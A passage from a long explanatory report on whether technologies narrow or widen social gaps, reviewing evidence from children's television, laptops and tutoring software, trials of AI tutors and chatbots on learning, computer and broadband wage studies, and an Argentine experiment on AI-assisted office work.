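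Hansen and Reich measured use, not learning, and they could only observe who signed up. A richer teenager who takes a free Harvard course may have learned the same material anyway, and a certificate may be worth little to an employer. The courses also came from two elite universities and mostly suited people who already had a good education. Even so, Wirz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in online news, which was also free to everyone and used most by people who were already advantaged.

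### Software that starts where the pupil is

The strongest result for a learning technology comes from an after-school programme in Delhi that used teaching software with middle-school pupils. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) studied 619 pupils who entered a lottery for vouchers covering the fees. After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the losers.

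Many pupils who won a place skipped sessions. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that a pupil who attended for 90 days would gain 0.6 standard deviations in maths and 0.39 in Hindi.

Pupils in the same grade were at very different levels, and the software gave each one material that matched what they already knew, which helps explain why stronger and weaker pupils improved by about the same amount. The weaker ones had been learning almost nothing at school, so the programme was a much bigger change for them. Because the gains were equal, the programme doesn't narrow the gap between two pupils who both attend, but it does narrow the gap between a poor pupil who attends and a richer one who doesn't, provided that someone pays the poor pupil's fees. If it were sold only at full price, it could widen the gap between rich and poor pupils.

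The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the software, because the pupils also got extra teaching time, including small-group sessions with an assistant, and lessons in a place where someone expected them to work. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* notes that gains from technology in developing countries often come from programmes that combine more teaching time with guidance. The families had also applied for the lottery, so they may have been more motivated than their neighbours.

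### When access was enough

Poorer children gained when the technology itself taught them something and they actually used it. The table sets those two conditions beside the results.

| Technology | Supplied a course of lessons? | Did poorer children use it to learn? | Effect on their schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame Street | Yes | Yes, in large numbers | Fewer fell behind, but the gain faded |
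| Home computers | No | Rarely in Romania, and homework time didn't change in California | None in California, lower grades or scores in Romania and North Carolina |
| Laptops in Peru | No | Teachers seldom used them in class | None, or slightly slower progress |
| Free university courses | Yes | Less than richer students did | Not measured |
| Teaching software in Delhi | Yes, at each pupil's level | Yes, with the fees paid | Large gains over a few months |

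Poorer children also seem to gain most from a technology when it replaces very little teaching, while a richer child with a tutor has less to gain. In 1970 only 9% of American three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds went to preschool, and little else on television taught letters and numbers. In Delhi, the weaker pupils were learning almost nothing in class. In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney doubts that any single programme could have such a large effect today, because none could attract such a large share of children.

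These conditions come from comparing a handful of studies that also differ in country, decade and age group. No trial gave the same children the same technology with and without lessons, so some other difference could explain part of the pattern. Neither of the two successes shows a lasting change in anyone's position. The Delhi trial lasted less than a school year, and the children who watched Sesame Street had no clear lead by the end of high school.

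An AI assistant can fall into either group. If Callum asks it to explain a chemistry problem and then tries the next one himself, he is using something close to the Delhi software. If he asks for the answers, the assistant is like a home computer, except that it also does his homework. Trials of AI tutoring compare versions of an assistant that allow one use or the other.

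## Does AI assistance narrow or widen gaps in what people can do unaided?

An assistant can act as a tutor that explains and asks questions, or as a substitute that does the work and removes the practice that would have built the skill. Marks for AI-assisted work can't separate the two effects, because they partly reflect what the assistant did. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of experiments, describes a trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants. Those who had ChatGPT wrote better essays, but the researchers detected no difference in how much they learned. Trials are more informative when people are tested after losing access to the assistant.

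### The same model with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these trials, which took place at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 practised maths in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the term's syllabus. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which used GPT-4 and behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which also used GPT-4 but drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

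Pupils who practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot, solved 48% more problems than pupils who used a textbook, and those who practised with GPT Tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, the equivalent of getting about 50 instead of 60. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

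The pupils with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as those with no AI, but no better on the test. The guardrails prevented the harm, and the pupils with no AI lost nothing that the test could detect. Four sessions at one school can't show what a year of such tutoring would do.

In March 2026, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues at Stanford judged in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that tools with guardrails showed more promise than general chatbots. By November the team had collected 52 strong causal studies, up from 20, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues reached a weaker conclusion in the new edition, that educational tools don't always beat general-purpose chatbots. Students seem to learn more when they use AI to understand new material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has a consistent effect.

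One of the newer trials, by Contractor and Reyes, gave some of its 211 participants an ordinary assistant and then tested them under supervision without it. Access raised their scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was taken away. American college students may be better than Turkish teenagers at learning from an assistant without built-in guardrails, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

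Walker and colleagues also describe evidence from ordinary coursework. After ChatGPT came out, students on an online maths platform spent less time on text problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which they couldn't easily paste. On supervised tests, their results on text problems also got worse relative to graph problems. One would expect this if the chatbot was replacing practice.

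### After the help stops

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured what people do just after they lose an AI assistant. In the best-controlled of their three experiments, 585 American adults solved fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with every solution, so they could type "answer?" to get the answer. After 11 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The AI group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the control group.

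A similar experiment on reading comprehension found a larger gap, 76% against 89%. The gap was larger still in the first fractions experiment, 57% against 74%, but that experiment was flawed. The researchers dropped people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass that check only with AI.

In the 585-person experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant.

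| Group | Share of the AI group | Unaided problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Said they didn't use it | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no assistant | | 77% |

Random assignment supports only the comparison between the whole AI group and the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for hints is safe or that asking for answers is harmful. The people who ignored the assistant had almost the same experience as the control group but did much better, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although their scores on three easy problems beforehand were not significantly higher. The people who asked for hints may also have differed from the start.

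The participants also can't have forgotten how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. They had missed a warm-up, and some were probably no longer willing to work through hard problems. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and participants could skip problems without penalty. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for the control group. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder.

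Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger effect on a skill that people were still learning. They gave 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that would write the whole solution on request. Anthropic reports that this half averaged 50% on a quiz without AI, compared with 67% for the others, and that the people with AI didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

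The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. Checking AI-written code also requires finding errors, so people who rely on an assistant while learning may end up less able to use one well.

Screen recordings showed six ways of working with the assistant. People who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86% on the quiz and took about 24 minutes. People who simply delegated averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes, so understanding the code took less than five extra minutes. But these averages come from 26 people divided among six groups, and the programmers chose their own way of working.

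### Results by family background

Few trials report whether richer and poorer students respond differently to AI, and Walker and colleagues conclude that the newer research adds little on this question. Three trials, however, give some evidence.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school English course for the World Bank at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 applied, and a lottery chose who got a place. They worked in pairs for up to twelve 90-minute sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a free assistant running on GPT-4. Teachers started each session with a prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor, then walked round to keep pupils on task. Afterwards, the lottery winners scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than the losers on a paper English test and 0.21 higher on their school's own English exam, which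 covered the whole year's work.

The losers got no extra lessons, so the result combines the effect of the assistant with that of up to 18 hours of supervised English. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways, and the effect stayed positive. It is more sensitive to the choice of schools. Leaving out the largest one cuts the overall gain, which includes digital and AI skills, from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16.

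Pupils from all family backgrounds gained, but those from better-off homes and those with better marks beforehand gained more. De Simone and colleagues heard that many of the poorest pupils had hardly used a computer before. A course like this would widen gaps within a class, but it could still narrow the gap between these pupils and richer children at private schools who didn't take it.

In England, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils preparing for GCSE science exams. Pupils who attract the Pupil Premium, extra school funding for disadvantaged children, gained 0.28 standard deviations, and other pupils gained 0.35. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real gap. The margin of error on the difference ran from about two marks in one direction to three in the other, and Medly's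 whole effect was two to three marks.

The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. Access to an AI tutor built into their courses lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 36th from the bottom. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated grade losses were larger among first-generation students, whose parents hadn't been through university.

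*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts findings like these with a more hopeful study by the same researcher, in which a small amount of AI-supported maths practice may have helped struggling middle-school pupils. An AI tutor may help when used in supervised lessons, even if one available throughout a degree course does harm.

The disadvantaged students did worse than their classmates in two of the three trials, gaining less in Nigeria and losing more in the United States. That is weak evidence for a general rule, but neither trial supports the hope that AI tutoring will help poorer students most.

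### Skill at asking and checking

Anand and Idan (2026) looked for other traits that predict who gains from AI in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some students were assigned by lottery to use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except AI. On an exam taken without AI, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%.

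Students who were more skilled at using ChatGPT gained more from it, while neither grades nor scores on an earlier test predicted who gained most. Anand and Idan call this skill "AI interaction competence". Novices who had it gained the most, much more than novices who lacked it.

Anand and Idan also gave some of the ChatGPT novices a concept map, a list of the main topics in a sensible order. These students scored 45% on average, against 38% for novices with ChatGPT alone, and the standard deviation was 14 points instead of 22. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the students with a map scored between 31% and 59%, compared with 16% to 60% for those without one. The map therefore seems to have helped the weakest students and done little for the strongest. Making a different group of novices study for an extra hour a day did not help.

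The difference in average scores was only weakly significant. Twenty people dropped out of the group without AI and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The exam was about language models, so students who were good at prompting them may have had a head start. The paper is also inconsistent about how it measured the skill, listing a self-assessment in the opening survey but later stating that participants were never asked to assess themselves. The finding agrees with the Italian survey and the car-negotiation experiment described earlier, which both linked people's results with AI to skill, but it doesn't show how much the skill matters.

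If skill at using AI matters more than grades, pupils with poor grades have a better chance with AI than they had with older technologies. The skill would still reproduce class differences if richer children were more likely to learn it, and Anand and Idan didn't test whether they are.

### Who gets a tutor and who gets an answer machine?

Sungu, a researcher on the Turkish trial, told FutureEd that students use AI "as an answer machine, not as a tool for learning". Many people predict that richer pupils will get supervised tutors while poorer pupils are left with answer machines.

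The best evidence comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies (OECD, 2026) and asked how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork and for what purposes. In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14% of students reported that they never or almost never used AI for any of the purposes listed. These students tended to come from poorer families, while frequent users tended to come from richer ones.

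The prediction fits the evidence on supervision better. About six in ten students had been set a task at school that involved judging the quality of AI-generated information, and disadvantaged students were less likely to report one. Head teachers in schools with more disadvantaged pupils also reported being less prepared for digital teaching. Students who had done such tasks and used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than non-users. But the tasks alone had no clear link with scores once the OECD adjusted for family background, so they may reflect a good school more than they improve results.

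Two facts count against the prediction. Guardrails cost little, since GPT Tutor used the same model as GPT Base, and the Nigerian course relied on a free assistant and a well-written prompt. Some schools and governments also aim guarded tutors at pupils who are behind. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils in remedial maths sessions used Khanmigo, a tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy that was set to coach them without giving answers. The British government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026).

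The same article describes a study in which AI tutors taught maths less effectively than human teachers, and one tool struggled to give good feedback. If that holds generally, a different division may appear, with poorer pupils getting the guarded AI tutor and richer pupils getting a person. Fesler and colleagues thought that AI would narrow gaps only if poorer school districts could pay for tools made for education. The Nigerian course suggests that the expensive part is having an adult present.

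None of these studies compares what richer and poorer pupils ask for when they have the same assistant. How often pupils use AI is a poor measure of this, because a pupil could use it every day to test herself or to write her essays. Chat records from a school that gives everyone the same assistant would show whether poorer pupils ask for answers more often.

### Do the heaviest users lose the most?

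If AI weakens people's own abilities, the better-off could be harmed most, because they use it most. The PISA results seem at first to support this. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so almost daily scored 481. The gap, which is adjusted for family background, equals roughly a year and a half of teaching.

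Gaps between richer and poorer students also narrowed between 2022 and 2025, which the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* attributes mostly to falling scores among advantaged students. In reading, scores fell most among students from wealthy families. Ara's *PISA in Spain* suggests access to AI as a possible reason for the same pattern in Spain, though the OECD reaches no conclusion about the cause.

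AI probably doesn't explain much of this. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, but about half of that fall came before ChatGPT existed. The average science score didn't change between 2022 and 2025. About one student in five uses AI almost daily for schoolwork, so if daily use lowered a student's science score by 28 points, that alone would have lowered the average by nearly 6 points (0.2 × 28). Struggling students may simply be more likely to let a chatbot draft their essays. Weekly users who asked AI to help them learn did about as well as non-users.

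Advantaged students scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged ones. Even if AI caused the entire 28-point difference, advantaged students would still be well ahead if all of them drafted essays with AI daily and no disadvantaged student did. Any narrowing would also come from advantaged students doing worse, which would help poorer pupils only when they compete for a fixed number of rewards.

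The American university trial suggests that richer students may not be harmed most, even if they use AI more, because first-generation students with the same tutor seem to have lost more. A student who uses an assistant twice as much as another but loses half as much for each hour of use loses the same amount overall.

It is still unclear whether such losses persist and create a lasting gap. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, Contractor and Reyes followed the gains they found for only a week, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on long-term effects. A programmer who learned to debug before AI arrived can probably recover the skill with practice, but a child who never learned fractions can't learn algebra, as Liu and colleagues point out, or the later material that depends on it. Young children therefore have the most to lose from AI that does the work for them and perhaps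 the most to gain from AI that tutors them, but most of the recent trials studied university students.

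## Did computers and broadband widen gaps in pay?

A new tool can widen pay gaps in two ways. Workers who have it may earn more than similar workers who don't, in which case wider access should close the gap. Or the tool may raise the value of skills that only some workers have, in which case the gap can grow even when everybody has the tool. Economists argued for years about which happened with office computers. Most of the evidence, including a later natural experiment with broadband, favours the skills explanation.

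### The race between education and technology

The usual measure of the gap is the college wage premium, the percentage by which graduates out-earn people who stopped at high school. In the United States it rose from 38% in 1979 to 55% in 1989.

Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, explain such changes as the result of a race. New technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, schools and universities raise the supply, and the premium rises when demand grows faster than supply. The idea fits in one formula:

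*W* = (*D*/*S*)^(1/σ)

*W* is graduates' pay divided by other workers' pay, *S* is the number of graduates divided by the number of other workers, and *D* measures how strongly employers prefer graduates. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. When σ is high, a shortage of graduates barely raises *W*.

Suppose the premium starts at 38%, so *W* is 1.38, and σ is 1.5. Over ten years, new technology raises *D* by 50%. The premium after those ten years depends on how many more people get degrees.

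| Growth in relative supply of graduates | *D*/*S* multiplied by | Premium after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 | 38% |
| 75% | 0.86 | 25% |

The technology is the same in every row, but the premium rises, stays the same or falls. If σ were 3 instead of 1.5, the premium in the first row would reach only 47%.

Goldin and Katz report that American pay gaps by education were exceptionally wide at the start of the twentieth century, narrowed in stages over the next eight decades, and widened sharply from the early 1980s. By 2005 the college premium was back at its 1915 level. They attribute much of the narrowing to the spread of high schools after about 1910, and much of the later widening to slower growth in the supply of graduates. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998) found in *Computing Inequality* that demand for graduates grew strongly and persistently from 1940 to 1996,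 so the growth began long before offices had computers.

Economists don't observe *D* but work it out from wages and numbers of graduates, so they can't use the formula to determine whether computers or something else raised demand. To find that out, they turned to data on individual workers.

### Did computers raise their users' pay?

The share of US workers who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in October 1984 to 37.4% in October 1989, according to a government survey. In 1989 computer users earned 38% more per hour than other workers, but college graduates were 29 percentage points more likely than high-school graduates to use a computer. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1993) therefore compared workers with the same education, experience and other characteristics, which cut the gap to about 21%. Comparing people in the same detailed occupation cut it to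 14%, and adding the same industry cut it to 11%.

Krueger estimated that workers who used computers on the job earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who didn't. Educated workers used computers more, so the spread of computers would have raised the reward for education. Each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.6% more pay in 1984 and about 8.6% more in 1989. Krueger estimated that computers accounted for a third to a half of that increase.

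The obvious objection is that employers gave computers to their best workers, who would have earned more anyway. Krueger tested it in several ways:

- People who used a computer only at home earned about 7% more than non-users, while those who used one only at work earned about 18% more. If the premium merely reflected the kind of person who uses computers, the two figures should have been closer.
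- In a separate survey of young workers who had stopped at high school, the premium was about 11%, and adjusting for test scores, school grades and parents' education hardly changed it.
- Secretaries who used computers earned 9% more in 1989 than secretaries who didn't. Temporary employment agencies in four cities put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for one without.
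- As computers reached less favoured workers, a premium based on favouritism should have shrunk. Between 1984 and 1989 it rose slightly.

Of the tasks people did on computers at work, email was associated with the highest pay, which Krueger attributed to its use by senior executives. This should have raised more doubt that computer use itself increased pay, since nobody would expect a secretary who learned to send email to earn an executive's salary.

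DiNardo and Pischke (1997) tested this kind of doubt in *The returns to computer use revisited*. Using three large surveys of German workers, they found a wage premium for computer use very similar to the American one. The same calculation also gave large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens and pencils at work, and for sitting down.

Almost every worker can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. The pencil premium must come from the sort of people and jobs that involve pencils, an influence Krueger's adjustments had failed to remove. The adjustments might equally have failed for computers. DiNardo and Pischke showed that this method couldn't measure what computer skills were worth, though the skills might still have had value. According to Spitz-Oener, research on the question more or less stopped after that. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*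 (Spitz-Oener, 2007) reopened it with a newer wave of the German data.

The timing also fits Krueger's account poorly. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, notes that most of the growth in inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s. In 1984 fewer than 10% of American workplaces had a personal computer. The paper also finds that computer use had some equalising effects. The pay gap between unmarried women and men in Krueger's data is a plausible example. Women were more likely than men to use a computer at work (43% against 32% in 1989), and unmarried women earned about 13% less than comparable unmarried men, but about 16% less after also adjusting for computer use.

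The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Richer Americans are much more likely to use Claude, but that doesn't show that Claude made them richer. If a firm where five people earn $40 an hour and five earn $25 bought AI licences for the first five, a survey the following week would find that AI users earn 60% more, although nobody's pay had changed. Adjusting for education and job title would shrink the gap, but the result might still not be AI's true effect on pay. A researcher who finds an AI premium could use the pencil test by checking whether the same data show a premium for having a desk or a company email address. If they do, the AI premium is poor evidence that AI raises pay.

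### What computers replaced

Computers may still have changed pay by changing which work employers needed. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) noted that the computers of the time worked by following explicit rules. They called a task routine if a programmer could specify every step in advance, as with much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" to explain why driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were not routine, since people do these things without being able to state the rules.

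Computers replaced people on routine tasks and made some nonroutine work more valuable. A lawyer who can search the whole literature does better research, and a manager with up-to-date market figures makes better decisions. Educated workers gained on average because they were more likely to do this kind of work.

The paper's model shows how that widens pay gaps. Suppose production depends equally on routine and nonroutine work, and a computer can do routine work as well as a person. An hour of either kind of work pays $20, and the computing needed to replace an hour of routine work also costs $20. If the price of computing halves, no employer will pay a person more than $10 for an hour of routine work. Employers then use four times as much routine work, most of it done by computers, for each hour of nonroutine work. Each nonroutine hour therefore produces more, and its pay doubles to $40.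 Workers who can switch to nonroutine work do so, and the others' pay falls to $10 an hour.

Every employer in this example can buy a computer at the same price, so nobody lacks access, yet the ratio between the two kinds of pay still rises from one to four. Real effects are much smaller because computers are not perfect replacements for people, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on anyone lacking access.

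To test the account, Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of American jobs to census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, workers did less routine work and more problem-solving and communication. This change was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, and it was small in the 1960s, before most of them had computers. It occurred at every level of education, so it wasn't simply a result of more people going to college. Autor and colleagues estimate that the change in tasks can explain 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. Nearly half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

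The list of nonroutine tasks in "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" is out of date. The paper stated in 2003 that very few programs could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, and AI assistants now do both. We therefore can't tell whom AI will favour from the finding that computers favoured graduates. We can still ask which tasks a machine takes over and which it supports, and workplace experiments with AI are the place to look for the answer.

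### Broadband in Norway

The best causal evidence comes from Norway, where parliament adopted a policy in the late 1990s of supplying broadband to every area at a uniform price. Money was limited, and mountains and fjords made some places expensive to connect, so broadband reached different municipalities in different years. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used these differences in timing to measure broadband's effect on pay between 2001 and 2007. As coverage rose in each municipality, they compared changes in pay there with changes elsewhere over the same years.

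That comparison works only if the places connected early weren't already heading for different wage growth. Akerman and colleagues found that earlier growth in pay and employment didn't predict when a municipality got broadband, and their results held when they left out the big cities. The table gives their estimates of what happened when a municipality went from no coverage to full coverage.

| Education | Hourly pay | Share of people in work |
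|---|---|---|
| College degree | 2.0% higher | 2.3 points higher |
| High school only | 0.8% lower, but could be chance | No clear change |
| No high-school diploma | 1.1% lower | No clear change |

Broadband therefore raised graduates' pay and slightly lowered the pay of the least educated. These effects were modest. In 2007 the average graduate earned about 30% more per hour than the average non-graduate, and without broadband the gap would have been roughly 27%.

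The policy made broadband available to everybody in an area, but not all firms subscribed. A rise of 10 percentage points in coverage led about 2.3% more firms to subscribe. The firms that subscribed soonest tended to employ more graduates and use computers more, so the firms best able to use broadband tended to get it first.

The results also fit the task account. For every 10 percentage points of extra broadband coverage, pay in jobs with a lot of abstract work rose by 0.9% relative to jobs with little. Pay in highly routine jobs fell by 0.2% relative to less routine ones. These estimates barely changed when Akerman and colleagues accounted for education, so the kind of work people did mattered as well as their education.

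Only about 20% of the rise in graduates' productivity reached their pay in the short run, and firms kept most of the rest. Firms' owners tend to be richer than their employees, so a comparison of wages alone leaves out this part of the effect on inequality.

The study measures whether broadband was available to households, not directly to firms, and its estimates of how broadband affected production come from firms that adopted it early. It also ends in 2007, too soon to show whether later workers gained the skills that broadband rewarded. But it shows that a pay gap can grow while a government is closing a gap in access.

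### Machines that replaced skilled workers

Technology has not always favoured skilled workers. In nineteenth-century America, factories replaced artisans such as shoemakers and cabinetmakers, who had made whole products by hand, with operatives who each did a few steps. The factories also employed some unskilled labourers and a few mechanics to keep the machines running. Canning firms brought in machines partly to undercut the high wages and bargaining power of their skilled workers.

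*De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023) used an 1899 US Department of Labor study of hand and machine production to examine why jobs came to require less skill. Powered machinery explained only 7% to 15% of the loss of skill in the sample. The division of work into smaller tasks, as workshops grew into factories, explained more. An artisan who had bought the same machine would still have faced competition from factories that employed lower-paid workers.

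*Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, which covers the same period, finds that the economy as a whole shifted toward higher-skill jobs. Across all industries, the share of low-skill jobs fell between 1850 and the early twentieth century, while the middle-skill share held steady and the high-skill share grew. The paper describes manufacturing as hollowing out, because the share of artisans fell while the shares of factory operatives and white-collar staff both rose.

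By the early twentieth century, factory technology had come to favor more skilled workers. Goldin and Katz, in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, studied industries between 1909 and 1929 and linked the change to electric motors and new production methods. Industries that used more machinery per worker and bought more of their power as electricity paid production workers substantially more and later employed better-educated ones.

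A machine's effect on pay depends on whose work it replaces. AI that lets novices do experts' work would resemble the early factory more than the office computer. It might narrow the gap between experts and novices while widening the gap between both groups and the firm's owners.

### Did the gaps close once nearly everyone had a computer?

Access to computers spread quickly. Adjusted for inflation and quality, the price of a new microcomputer fell by 28% a year between 1982 and 1988, or about 86% in total. By 1993 nearly half of American workers used a computer keyboard at work, according to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* Home computers and internet connections later became common too.

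The college premium kept rising as access spread. It has mostly levelled off since about 2010 but remains far above its 1979 level. Universal access didn't bring it down, a result that the task account would predict and that unequal access alone can't explain.

The pay advantage from knowing how to use a computer seems to have been easier to erode than the advantage from a degree. Krueger found that the premium for using a computer tended to be smaller in occupations where more people used one, and expected the overall premium to fall as schools taught computing. Temporary agencies would not pay for a degree, but many were already training secretaries in word processing before placing them, nearly always at the agency's expense, even though the secretaries could take the skill elsewhere.

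The Norwegian results show the difference between the two kinds of gap.

| | Gap from lack of access | Gap from how skills and tools combine |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | People with the tool, compared with similar people without it | People whose skills the tool makes more valuable, compared with others who have the same tool |
| Example from Norway | A graduate in a connected area earned about 2% more than she would have without broadband | With broadband available to both, the graduate gained 2% and a worker with no diploma lost 1% |
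| What happens when everyone has the tool | It closes | It stays until more people gain the skills or the technology changes |

If AI affects pay the way broadband did, giving Callum the same assistant as Ines at work will remove only the first kind of gap, the gap in access. How much of the second kind remains will depend on which of their tasks the assistant does for them. The gap in access may also last longer with AI than it did with computers. A secretary who learned word processing in 1989 kept most of the benefit for years, but a new frontier model can open another gap in access every few months.

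## Does AI assistance narrow or widen gaps at work?

Office computers replaced people on routine tasks and made graduates' work more valuable. AI assistants can also draft, analyse and argue, so they take over part of what employers have paid graduates to do. Most workplace experiments have found that AI assistants narrow gaps by helping less skilled workers more, though some studies have found the opposite. There is much less evidence on whether these gains raise workers' pay.

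### An office task with and without AI

Most earlier experiments compared colleagues in the same job, whom employers had already selected for similar ability. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45, rather than one firm's employees, and gave them the same kind of office task. Of the participants, 520 had finished high school but less than half of any further course, and 654 had completed more than half of a degree or similar course.

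Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. An attached report contained text, a chart and a table. They had to write back, answer three questions about the problem and propose a solution. About half of them, chosen at random, got a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded. Good answers earned gift cards worth up to $18.

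Another OpenAI model graded each reply ten times, giving content twice as much weight as writing. Because the model might favour AI-written prose, two economics students also graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI. The correlations between their marks and the model's were above 0.9.

The table gives average scores in standard deviations, counted from the average of less educated people who worked without AI.

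| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| More educated | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | |

Without AI, 49.5% of less educated people and 64.7% of more educated people found the root cause of the problem. With AI, 84.1% and 88.1% did. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

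A gap can also shrink because a test is so easy that everyone gets full marks. Among people with AI, only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored near the maximum, so this can't explain most of the narrowing, although it may hide some of the gap. About 35% of those who started didn't finish, but the rate was similar with and without AI. Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, which would make the measured gains too small.

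### Why the gap narrowed but did not close

In the chat logs, more and less educated people relied on the assistant about equally. On average, they sent almost three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task's parts. About two-thirds told the assistant to draft the reply. Everyone could therefore get an organised diagnosis in fluent prose, which less educated people had found harder to produce alone, so they gained more.

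More educated people got somewhat more out of the same tool. They gave it more detailed guidance on how to think through the problem and were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request. Overall, 64% of users pasted in the assistant's text whole. Less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to do this, while more educated people more often combined the text with their own writing.

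Together, the measures of how people used the assistant explain about half of the variation in users' scores. Better prompting may not have caused all of that variation, because people who think clearly about a problem probably also write clear requests. Experience may have helped too, since 77% of the more educated users had tried AI before, compared with 68% of the less educated.

Afterwards, everyone explained the root cause to the boss and answered two multiple-choice questions without the assistant. The more educated led by 0.300 standard deviations among people who had worked alone and by 0.200 among people who had been able to use AI. The 0.200 gap is larger than the 0.139 gap on the task itself, but the follow-up was a different test with its own scale, so the right comparison is with 0.300. The fall from 0.300 to 0.200 could easily be due to chance.

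Less educated people who had worked with AI scored 0.171 higher on the follow-up than those who had worked alone. The experiment therefore found no sign of the loss of unaided skill seen in some of the trials described earlier. But the follow-up questions came within minutes and concerned the same problem, so they are weak evidence about lasting ability.

What people remembered depended on how they worked. Cruces and colleagues grouped the participants with AI access by how long they spent on the task and how much of it they asked for help with.

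| Help from AI | Time on the task | Score on the task | Score afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| More | Less | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Less | More | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Less | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

A boss who read only the emails couldn't tell the people in the first row from those in the second, but one who asked them a question in a meeting probably could. Participants chose how to work, so the extra time may not have caused the better follow-up scores.

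### Levelling depends on who uses AI

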